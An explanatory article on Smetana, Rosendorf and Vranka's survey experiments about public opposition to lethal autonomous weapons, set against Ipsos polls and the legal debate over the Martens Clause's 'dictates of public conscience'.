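# Michal Smetana's surveys and the debate on banning lethal autonomous weapons

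## The proposed ban and the appeal to public opinion

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (autonomous weapons), which campaigners call "killer robots", are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. A coalition of non-governmental organisations has pressed governments since 2013 to prohibit them by treaty. One of its regular arguments is that the public opposes them, and polls have found majority opposition in most countries surveyed. A government might treat this opposition as ordinary political pressure, to weigh against military advantage, but the campaigners hold that it also counts in law. In either case, the strength of the argument depends largely on whether people object to the weapons as such or because they assume the weapons will kill the wrong people.

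Michal Smetana, a political scientist at Charles University and director of the Peace Research Center Prague, works with colleagues on survey experiments that test how far attitudes to autonomous weapons shift when the facts of a scenario change. His university staff page lists three papers on these weapons, from 2022, 2024 and 2026, among a much larger body of work on nuclear weapons and public opinion. Ondřej Rosendorf is the first author of all three, Marek Vranka co-wrote them, and Anja Dahlmann co-wrote the last.

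### The weapons, the talks and the campaign

A remote-controlled drone may navigate, land or refuel without a pilot's help, but a person still decides what it hits. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024) distinguishes autonomous weapons from other military machines by whether a person makes that decision. Its example of an autonomous weapon is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, or flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Harpy detects enemy radar signals and dives at their source. Once it has found a target that fits its programmed parameters, the people who launched it can no longer call it off. Autonomous weapons of a kind therefore already exist, though the Harpy attacks radar equipment and the public debate is mostly about machines that target people.

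Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of arms. Its members took up the subject in 2013 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016 to recommend what to do. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia did so in November 2018, when, according to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, most of the states present wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations again in November 2026.

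The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is the coalition behind the demand for a treaty. It formed in October 2012, went public the next year and has more than 300 member organisations. Human Rights Watch co-founded it and coordinated it for some years. In 2018 Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. The campaign now wants one treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for instance because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate. It would also prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, even those under human control, because the campaign argues that a machine reduces people to objects when it processes them through sensors. It would regulate the remaining systems.

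### Why campaigners cite the public conscience

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the campaigners invoke the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that dates back to the Hague Conventions. A modern version appears in Article 1 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Under this version, in cases not covered by the Protocol or any other agreement, civilians and combatants remain "under the protection and authority" of the general principles of international law, which derive from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

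The Martens Clause gives campaigners a legal standard to appeal to before any ban exists. Human Rights Watch (2018) reads it as creating a duty to consider the moral implications of new technology. *Heed the Call*, its 46-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concluded that fully autonomous weapons would violate both the clause's principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The claim about conscience requires evidence of what the public thinks, which the polls are meant to supply. Campaigners argue that if most people find the weapons abhorrent, using them would go against the public conscience, and states ought to write that into a treaty. Lawyers disagree about how much weight the clause can carry, but social scientists can check the factual premise about public opinion.

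### What the polls found

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, conducted an early survey of public opinion on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had cited the Martens Clause in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, and Carpenter later explained on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that she wanted to know whether public revulsion was as widespread as the report implied. The pollster YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans on 10–12 May 2013. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that respondents first read that drones have a human pilot but that several nations were developing robots able to "independently make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". They then said how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. The most common answer was strong opposition, at 39%, and another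 16% were somewhat opposed, for a total of 55% against. A further 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. A second question described the campaign for a treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to take a life, which 53% supported and 19% opposed.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers, which later pollsters mostly did not. She reported on Duck of Minerva (2013) that many unsure respondents leaned towards caution, including one who wrote that the idea "sounds like something I would oppose". Supporters talked mainly about protecting American troops, but active-duty troops were the group most strongly opposed. When she presented the data in Geneva in 2014, Carpenter argued on the political-science site Good Authority that most opponents had moral reasons, which could not be put down to "hype". Three of the four most common labels for opponents' comments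 were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians".

Campaigners most often cite polls that the market research company Ipsos carried out for the campaign. Between 26 November and 7 December 2018, Ipsos questioned 18,795 adults online in 26 countries. Respondents read that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike the drones of the day, could choose their own targets and attack them with no person involved. They were then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Ipsos (2019) reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* that 61% of respondents across the 26 countries were opposed, 22% were in support and 17% were unsure.

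Opposition ranged from 37% in India to 78% in Turkey and exceeded 50% in 22 countries.

| Country (2018) | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | 12% |
| South Korea | 74% | 15% |
| Germany | 72% | 14% |
| China | 60% | 32% |
| Russia | 59% | 18% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 21% |
| United States | 52% | 24% |
| Japan | 48% | 14% |
| Brazil | 46% | 36% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% |
| India | 37% | 50% |

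Human Rights Watch pointed out that majorities in Russia and the United States opposed weapons whose prohibition their governments were resisting. The figures need some care, because Ipsos treated its samples as nationally representative in only 16 of the 26 countries. In the others, which include India, China, Russia and Turkey, the people it reached online were richer and better connected than the general population. Opinion also shifted between surveys. In a similar Ipsos survey in January 2017, 56% were opposed, and Human Rights Watch took the rise to 61% as a sign that public sentiment was "hardening". Ipsos had also reworded the question slightly and added three countries. Human Rights Watch's own country breakdown shows that in under two years opposition rose 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey but fell 10 points in Russia. Swings of that size suggest that many respondents had hardly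 thought about the question.

Ipsos repeated the survey between 20 November 2020 and 8 January 2021, asking 20,505 adults in 28 countries the same question. The result barely changed, with 61% opposed, 21% in support and 17% without an opinion (Ipsos, *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). India was again the exception, with 56% in support. Human Rights Watch (2021), which put total opposition at 62%, quoted its advocacy director, Mary Wareham, who saw public concern as a signal for political leaders to act now. The Stop Killer Robots campaign used the surveys the same way in its guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), placing "more than three in every five people" beside its call for a treaty.

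These polls are old, and newer ones give a less uniform picture. In January 2026 Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units with no human intervention. The last was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, a much milder result than the earlier finding of 61% opposed. The wording may partly explain this, since the item describes a defensive system and mentions "enemy units", not people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that asking about an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition.

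The results of American polls vary just as much with the question. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons, a broader category than autonomous weapons, while 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if another country was building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). In a March 2026 Morning Consult poll for an advocacy group, 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment (Rocco, *New Poll*, 2026).

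In the most demanding of the recent American surveys, University of Maryland researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments on both sides before asking for their views. Even then, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of autonomous weapons. The share had been 81% in 2024, as the Program for Public Consultation reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Majorities of 60–64% also found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties. This is better evidence for the campaign than the Ipsos totals, because it shows that most respondents supported a treaty even after hearing the case against it. However, the researchers presented the reduction in casualties as one side's claim and did not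 ask respondents to suppose that it was true.

### Which objections would survive better weapons?

When Ipsos asked opponents of autonomous weapons for their reasons in its 2020–21 survey, 66% said the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% said they could suffer technical failures. Some of these reasons are likely to last longer than others.

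Worry about malfunction is a contingent objection because better technology could remove it. If engineers built a weapon that mistook civilians for fighters less often than human operators do, someone who objected only to mistakes would have no objection left. The belief that a machine should never decide to kill a person is non-contingent because it applies however good the technology becomes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note that objections about accountability can be of either kind. Some people may be satisfied if the law makes somebody, such as the commander, answerable for whatever the weapon does. Others may think it unjust to blame a person for a choice that no person made, and better technology would not remove that objection.

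The distinction matters for a lasting ban because opposition based on contingent objections could fade as the weapons improve. A treaty that depended on that opposition would then lose public support at about the time when armies most wanted to break it.

The Ipsos answers offer only limited support for the non-contingent reading. The moral line was the top reason, but only opponents were counted: 66% of them chose it, or roughly 40% of everyone surveyed. Respondents could also tick several reasons, so the answers do not show whether someone who ticked both the moral line and technical failures would find the first sufficient on its own. Carpenter's written comments are ambiguous in the same way. Concern for civilians is a moral concern, but it counts against autonomous weapons only as long as they are the greater danger to civilians. She found no sign that her respondents had considered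 that such weapons might spare foreign civilians.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also question such polls because the pollster asks about autonomous weapons in war without specifying an alternative. A pacifist who dislikes all weapons therefore gives the same answer as someone who objects to autonomy in particular.

A survey experiment is a way around both problems. Researchers write several versions of a text that differ in one detail and randomly assign respondents to read one of them, whereas a poll asks everyone the same question. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, pacifism and everything else, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from that detail. Carpenter's survey included a small experiment in which some respondents read about "robotic weapons" and others about "lethal robots", to test whether the campaign's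 vocabulary was affecting the results.

Smetana and his co-authors vary the facts they give respondents rather than the vocabulary. Respondents choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for the same strike. Both options are weapons, so a pacifist's opposition to all weapons gives no reason to prefer either one. Some respondents read nothing about which drone errs more, and their answers provide a baseline for aversion to the autonomous drone. Others learn how often each drone misidentifies civilians as targets. That information should make no difference if the objection to autonomous weapons is wholly non-contingent, but it made a large difference in the 2022 American experiment.

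## What Smetana and his co-authors found

The two-drone experiment, run in June 2022, was the second of three studies. The first was about how people judge a strike that has already killed civilians. In the third, the researchers extended their work on error rates to other countries.

### Approval and blame after a strike

For *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave US citizens an account of a military strike that killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous the weapon, the less respondents approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was. The level of autonomy did not change how much they blamed the commanders and operators. An earlier version, *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019), has the same abstract, so the answers date from 2019 or earlier.

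Civilians died whichever weapon the respondents read about, so the drop in approval cannot come simply from respondents guessing that an autonomous weapon would kill civilians and a piloted one would not. Respondents could still have judged machine error more harshly. Psychologists have found that people forgive human mistakes more readily than mistakes by algorithms, a tendency they call algorithm aversion. Someone with this tendency would think worse of the autonomous strike without believing that machines must never kill.

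Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka concluded that ordinary citizens still hold humans morally responsible for the deaths, which bears on the campaigners' argument that nobody would answer for what an autonomous weapon does. But one experiment cannot settle how Americans assign blame. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) examined support, trust and blame in three further survey experiments on a representative American sample. They described the existing research as thin and its data as often inconsistent.

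### A choice between two drones

For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the three researchers recruited 999 adult US citizens through the online survey platform Prolific between 7 and 9 June 2022. All read about a fictional UN-mandated operation in Nigeria against the jihadist group Boko Haram. The multinational force, which includes the United States, has intelligence about a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander is deciding whether to send a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Both drones keep UN troops out of danger, and either may mistake civilians for targets.

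The researchers randomly divided respondents into five groups. The control group read nothing more. The other four read how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in previous operations. In the "equal risk" group, the two drones erred equally often. In the "unequal risk" group, the remote-controlled drone had a modestly higher risk of error, and in the "highly unequal risk" group, a much higher one. The last group read the equal figures and a statement that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians.

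The researchers kept the stated risks low because respondents might have seen any strike with a high risk to civilians as indiscriminate, whichever drone carried it out. They drew partly on data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which suggest that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

Respondents then said which drone they wanted the commander to use. They could answer "neither", but those who did still had to pick a drone, and the main analysis uses these forced choices. Researchers who study attitudes to nuclear weapons often use a similar two-way measure. It allows a clean comparison between the weapons, but choosing a drone does not mean endorsing the strike. Someone who wanted no strike still counts as preferring one of the drones, and someone who supports a treaty ban might pick the autonomous drone because it seemed likely to kill fewer villagers.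 An appendix reports an alternative analysis with "neither" as a middle category.

### From 7% to two-thirds

Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. For the other groups, the article's text gives odds ratios. A group's odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the other one, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The ratio was 2.011 for the equal-risk group relative to the control group, 10.24 for the unequal-risk group relative to the equal-risk group, and 1.241 for the highly unequal-risk group relative to the unequal-risk group.

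These ratios are enough to reconstruct the percentages. A share of 7% means odds of 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. Multiplying by 2.011 gives odds of 0.151, which is a share of 0.151 / 1.151, or 13%. Repeating the step with 10.24 and then 1.241 gives 61% and 66%.

These results are slightly off because 7% is a rounded figure. The control group had 216 members, so 7% could be either 15 or 16 people, and only 16 gives a whole number of people in the next group. Starting from 16, the calculation gives the counts below, which reproduce all the odds ratios to the last digit and fit the reported significance tests. All the percentages except the control group's 7% are reconstructions.

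| Group | Stated risk to civilians | Respondents | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None given | 216 | 16 (7%) |
| Equal risk | Same for both drones | 202 | 28 (14%) |
| Equal risk + responsibility | Same for both, with accountable officers | 189 | 31 (16%) |
| Unequal risk | Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 117 (62%) |
| Highly unequal risk | Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 137 (67%) |

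Nearly all the increase comes between equal and unequal risk, where the share rises from 14% to 62%. The odds rise tenfold, but the likelihood rises only about four and a half times. The further rise to 67% was not statistically significant. If the bigger gap in risk had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 31% of the time. With groups of this size, the true effect of the bigger gap could be anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 14.

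The jump is so steep partly because respondents had to choose one of the two drones. When the drones err equally often, even a slight preference for a human pilot is enough to decide the choice, and 86% chose the piloted drone. When the autonomous drone errs less, a slight preference is no longer enough. The question didn't measure how strongly people preferred one drone, so the 86% probably includes many people who objected only mildly to the autonomous drone.

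About a third of the highly unequal group (67 of 204) still chose the drone that misidentified more civilians. Some of them may hold a non-contingent objection that outweighs the extra deaths. Others may not have believed the figures. The researchers checked whether respondents remembered the stated risk, but respondents could have remembered it and still doubted it.

The sample also differed from the American public. The researchers set quotas for gender and party, but 63% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 48% in the census figures they used. Independents made up 33% of the sample and 44% of a Gallup poll. Sampling weights correct for such differences by counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. With weights, the difference between the control and equal-risk groups is no longer statistically significant, and it also disappears when the analysis leaves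 out people who failed the memory check. The large jump between equal and unequal risk remained in the researchers' checks.

### What respondents assumed about errors

The equal-risk group was told that both drones err equally often. If this made the autonomous drone more attractive to them than to the control group, some people must have assumed that it errs more. The experimental evidence for this is fragile, as the weighted analysis shows, but a separate survey supports it more firmly. The researchers gave 300 other Americans the control group's text and asked them to estimate each drone's risk of misidentification. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

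Both estimates are far above the one-in-eight figure that helped guide the experiment, so the equal-risk text probably changed how respondents saw both drones, as well as removing the gap between them.

Respondents who saw the autonomous drone as relatively safer were also more likely to choose it, with an odds ratio of 1.036. If that ratio applies to each percentage point of difference in estimated risk, closing the average gap of 18 points would multiply the odds of choosing the autonomous drone by about 1.9, close to the 2.0 that the experiment produced by telling people the risks were equal. At the same rate, a tenfold rise in the odds would require a difference of about 66 points, but in the experiment a modest difference was enough. Respondents who read the figures seem to have chosen largely by which drone erred less, paying little attention to the size of the difference. One reason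 may be that people tend to decide on a single fact when a short text presents it as the only difference between two options. They would receive information about a real weapon alongside much else, including doubts about whoever supplied the figures.

The respondents' own explanations also suggest that they worried about error. Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone gave reasons of this kind. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet", an objection that would no longer apply if AI improved enough. But worry about error does not explain all of the aversion. Even people in the survey of 300 who estimated the two risks as roughly equal tended to prefer the human pilot.

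### Accountable officers made no measurable difference

Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's choice. Critics reply that existing law already covers the people who programme a weapon or decide to deploy it. Respondents who read the text about accountable officers were given the critics' reply. If much of the opposition came from fear that nobody would be punished, that text should have raised support for the autonomous drone.

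The statement about officers had no detectable effect. The reconstructed shares are 14% without it and 16% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.484). The researchers also found no detectable effect when they applied sampling weights and when they repeated the comparison in a larger survey. Only eight of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

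The larger survey, of 1,037 other Americans, helps in interpreting the null result. Respondents compared the two drones on several points, and 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous one, while 55% thought it would be harder to hold someone morally responsible. But respondents who saw these differences were no more likely than others to reject the autonomous drone. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka caution that responsibility may still matter to the public, since a single sentence about accountable officers may have been too little to reassure anyone. Such a sentence could in any case reassure only people whose objection depends on whether someone would be held accountable.

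### Dignity and the ethics of killing by program

The researchers had to study dignity differently. They could vary the error rate between groups, but not whether a machine makes the decision to kill, because that is what defines an autonomous weapon. They therefore measured how much each respondent cared about dignity and looked for a link with the choice of drone. They surveyed the same people again a month after the experiment, and 836 of the 999 answered.

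Their measure averages three ratings on a six-point scale. Respondents said how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also read about a government plan to introduce an autonomous execution module in prisons, and rated whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People with higher scores were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. The link stayed significant after the researchers controlled for age, politics and attitudes to robots, but it disappeared when they applied sampling weights. The researchers suggest this may be because fewer young people returned for the second survey.

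The link also depended on which text people had read. Among those told that the autonomous drone was modestly or much safer for civilians, the dignity score had no significant association with the choice. The researchers infer that many people set aside their concern for dignity when respecting it would lead to more targeting errors.

The inference is plausible, but each group had only about 200 members before some dropped out, so a weak link could easily go undetected. The measure also combines different beliefs. Agreeing that only humans should kill humans is very close to opposing autonomous weapons, but someone could want terrorists treated with dignity and have no view about machines. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka acknowledge that the measure may miss parts of the dignity argument.

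In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by computer program and death at the hands of a remote pilot, but 41% considered killing by the program less ethical. Respondents were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone if they thought killing by the program was less ethical, but not if they thought it was less dignified.

The written answers in the main experiment fit this pattern. Nobody used the word "dignity", but some respondents objected on principle, including one who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others pointed out that computers have no compassion. These answers are evidence that a minority of respondents held a non-contingent objection that the language of dignity doesn't capture.

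The researchers also compared how well eight perceived differences between the drones predicted which one people preferred, using control-group respondents who had rated the drones before choosing. Three of the eight predicted a preference for the autonomous drone, namely the beliefs that it was less likely to misidentify targets, more likely to accomplish the mission and more ethical. Beliefs about cost and about whether leaders would feel less restrained in using force made no significant difference. The analysis covers only about 160 people, so it could have missed weaker influences. The result for mission success agrees with a 2016 finding by the political scientist Michael Horowitz that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when they were militarily more useful than the alternatives. Part of the preference for human pilots at equal risk may therefore reflect doubts about effectiveness,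 which better technology could also remove.

### The same question in four countries

All the respondents in the American experiment were American, and the target was a terrorist group, which may have made them readier to accept any effective weapon. Both features limited how far the findings could be generalized. In *Mind over Metal*, a 2026 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both by running an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered it, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. Besides the information about targeting risks, they varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

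The public responded similarly to the risk information in all four countries, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from Smetana's own institute, the Peace Research Center Prague. The enemy's identity had no significant effect. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

The finding about the enemy removes an obvious objection to the earlier experiment, that Americans accepted the autonomous drone only because its targets were Boko Haram fighters. The similar response to risk matters more for the debate over a ban, because it suggests that elastic attitudes are not peculiar to Americans. The four countries differ widely in their politics and in their attitudes to military force, but they are only four, and none is at war on its own territory, which might change how people weigh the risks.

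China's position is harder to reconcile with the older polls. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, China did not stand out among these four countries, and support was slightly higher in Brazil than in China. But the Ipsos question did not mention error rates or a particular enemy, so the two results do not show that Chinese opinion has changed.

The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues provides evidence of a principled objection outside the American samples. They measured how strongly respondents rejected life-and-death decisions by machines as morally unacceptable. Respondents who held this view more strongly tended to support fully autonomous lethal force less. The view had little to do with attitudes to military AI in general, which depended more on whether people saw AI as beneficial and on how hawkish they were. They did not ask about opposition that depends on outcomes, so their survey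 does not measure how many of these objectors would accept an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians.

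## Whether survey answers can show what the public conscience dictates

Campaigners who treat public opposition as a legal matter rely on an argument with four steps:

1. The Martens Clause has legal force of its own.
2. It is possible to observe what the public conscience dictates.
3. The public conscience condemns autonomous weapons.
4. States should therefore ban them.

Social scientists disagree about whether surveys can show what the public conscience dictates, and about which kind of survey would. Surveys cannot establish the legal force of the Martens Clause, which is a question for lawyers.

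### The legal force of the clause

The clause began as a compromise about military occupation. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty that spelled out the rights and duties of occupying armies. Smaller states feared that it would protect civilians too little. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens resolved the dispute with a wording that let people appeal to humanity and the public conscience in cases the treaty did not cover. Since 1925, most treaties that prohibit weapons have included a version of the clause, and one appears in the preamble of the CCW.

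Lawyers read the clause in three main ways. On the narrow reading, it only restates that customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of state practice, still binds states where no treaty applies. A weapon isn't lawful merely because no treaty mentions it, but the public conscience adds nothing to custom. On the broad reading, humanity and conscience are legal standards in their own right, and a weapon that offends against either is unlawful even without a treaty. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that where a rule of international law is in doubt, lawyers should interpret it in the way that best fits the demands of conscience.

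In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch objects that the narrow reading makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant, although lawyers normally assume that every term in a treaty means something. Without insisting on the broad reading, it argues that the clause at least obliges states to take humanity and conscience into account when they assess a new weapon. But its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* "obviously relies" on the broad reading, according to Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who discussed the clause in a 2017 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He adds that powerful states have typically preferred the narrow one.

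The more modest claim, that governments must take the public conscience into account, is easier to defend but less useful to campaigners. A government that studied public opinion carefully would have met that duty even if it then bought the weapons, and its purchase would be unlawful only under the broad reading.

Human Rights Watch also makes an argument that does not depend on public opinion. It holds that autonomous weapons violate the principles of humanity, the other standard in the clause, because a machine cannot feel compassion or grasp the value of the life it takes. It argues that even a weapon that protected civilians adequately would violate these principles.

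### Evidence of conscience besides polls

Human Rights Watch bases its claim about conscience on more than polls. It cites condemnations by religious leaders, scientists, technology companies and Nobel-level figures in disarmament and human rights, and it argues that experts' open letters reflect conscience "even better than surveys do" because experts have thought about the matter more deeply. It also counts the positions of governments. By July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban and more than 100 wanted some kind of legally binding instrument. Almost every state that spoke at the CCW meeting in April 2018 stressed the need for human control over the use of force.

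Human Rights Watch treats this last point as support for a ban, arguing that requiring meaningful human control amounts to banning weapons without it. But far more governments endorsed human control than a ban, so many of them either understood the phrase differently or did not want to commit to a ban. The report also recommends that states speak out against the weapons "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". If statements by governments and campaigners can develop the public conscience, they are partly attempts to shape it, so they are harder to use as independent evidence of what it already was.

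Sparrow doubts that polls or experts can reveal the public conscience, although he has argued that autonomous weapons would violate combatants' rights. The relevant public is the whole world, which nobody knows how to poll reliably. Answers depend on wording, few respondents know much about the weapons, and opinion can change fast enough to leave the law uncertain from one year to the next. Relying on experts poses a different problem, since many live in the countries developing the weapons and work closely with the military.

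Sparrow distinguishes "the conscience of the public", the sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after open and inclusive debate. In such a debate people have to give reasons that might persuade others, and Sparrow thinks this moves them away from narrow self-interest. The University of Maryland survey, in which 74% of Americans still favoured a treaty after reading arguments on both sides, comes closer to his standard than the Ipsos polls do. But its respondents did not debate with one another, and all lived in one country.

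### The exchange between Horowitz and Carpenter

Political scientists had argued over the same problem a year before Sparrow's post. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) put a version of Carpenter's question to a convenience sample of Americans, who were easy to recruit but not necessarily representative of the population. Among those given no context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Others read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early to argue" that public opposition means the weapons violate the public conscience.

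Carpenter first argued that researchers who want to know what people think should ask a plain question and let them explain their answers, because leading questions can produce almost any result. She also thought Horowitz had chosen scenarios that favoured the weapons. None of them described a robot that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians, although her own respondents had raised such fears. If he had tested only scenarios like these, opposition would presumably have risen.

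Carpenter's deeper objection was that Horowitz had not measured conscience at all. In her view, conscience is what holds people back from doing something that would serve their interests. She compared his scenarios to the "ticking time bomb" used in surveys about torture, where respondents must assume that torturing a prisoner will save lives. Such a question makes some people more willing to accept torture, but they may still object to it morally. In a comment beneath Horowitz's reply on Duck of Minerva, she wrote that he had in effect asked people to "turn their consciences off" while they answered.

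Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether context changes attitudes, and it did. He left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them. He thought it more informative to test whether people would still oppose the weapons after hearing about their advantages, which would have been strong evidence for her view. He also questioned whether a plain question is neutral, since many people have no settled opinion on autonomous weapons, a pacifist will oppose them simply because they are weapons, and moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words. He argued that anyone who claims to speak for humanity's conscience should have to meet a high standard of proof.

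Horowitz's argument weakens any confident claim that the public conscience has condemned the weapons. It does not show that the public conscience accepts them, and he did not say that it did. Carpenter conceded that American data were not enough and that opinion polls are a crude way to measure conscience. They still disagree about whether someone who changes their answer after learning a new fact has set their conscience aside.

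### Sparing civilians as a reason of conscience

The Prague experiments weaken Carpenter's deeper objection. In his scenarios, Horowitz appealed to military advantage and the safety of American soldiers, which Carpenter could reasonably call interests. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka instead varied the danger to civilians in a Nigerian village, and their American respondents gained nothing personally if fewer villagers died. Carpenter had accepted that people who support autonomous weapons because they expect the weapons to protect civilians are making a moral argument. By that standard, many of the respondents who switched to the autonomous drone when it erred less were following their consciences.

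This also blurs the contrast that the researchers' own institute, the Peace Research Center Prague, draws when it asks whether negative attitudes reflect "deeply rooted moral objections or more flexible judgments". A judgment can be both, because someone firmly committed to sparing civilians will change their mind about a weapon when they learn that it kills more or fewer civilians than they had thought.

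Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios is weaker than it seems. No group read that the autonomous drone erred more often, but only 7% chose that drone when they knew nothing about its record, so support could hardly have fallen much further. The separate survey of risk estimates also suggests that people already assumed the autonomous drone was more dangerous.

Her objection to hypothetical facts has more force. Respondents had to accept that the autonomous drone was safer, and nobody has shown that this is true of any real weapon used in a populated area. A campaigner could say that the Martens Clause should be applied to weapons as they are, and that the control group's overwhelming preference for a human pilot is therefore the better guide. That is reasonable, but if people reject the weapons because they believe them to be inaccurate, the polls support only the claim that the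 public conscience condemns inaccurate weapons. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters. The clause would add most by supporting an objection that existing law does not cover, that a machine should not decide to kill even when it makes fewer mistakes.

The experiment is less favourable to campaigners on that objection, though it does not refute them. About a third of respondents refused the autonomous drone even when it was much safer for civilians. In the 2020–21 Ipsos survey, roughly 40% of all respondents opposed the weapons and selected the reason that machines should not be allowed to kill. The two results may not reflect the same principled minority, because Ipsos questioned people in 28 countries while the experiment used an American online panel, and some of those who refused the safer drone may have doubted the safety figures.

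Respondents also faced different questions in the two kinds of survey. In the Ipsos survey, they could tick the moral objection without considering what they would give up to keep to it. In the experiment, keeping to the principle meant accepting more civilian deaths, so respondents had to weigh one moral reason against another, and most gave more weight to the civilians. This shows how they ranked the two reasons in that case, but not whether those who ticked the moral objection in the polls were sincere.

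Two-thirds of respondents picked the safer autonomous drone, but they had to choose between two weapons, so the result doesn't show that two-thirds think it should be legal. A respondent could pick the autonomous drone and still want it banned, just as someone who opposes the death penalty can say which method of execution is less cruel.

There is no obvious way to word a question that avoids all of these problems. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous...*, agreed that the Martens Clause gives the public a say but warned that many polls are open to bias, for instance because they ask about one application and not about the general features of the technology. A question about a single drone strike on Boko Haram is open to that criticism, since it may miss objections that the strike does not bring out. *Algorithmic Aversion?* makes nearly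 the opposite complaint, that questions without context may count general pacifism as opposition to autonomous weapons.

### A principle and a concrete system

In their nine-country survey of January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked the same 9,000 people both kinds of question. They measured principled opposition with three statements, including that machines should never decide about life and death without human control and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The table shows average answers to these two statements and ratings of the fully autonomous defence system in six of the countries, all on scales from 1 to 7.

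| Country | Machines should never decide about life and death | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable | The autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |

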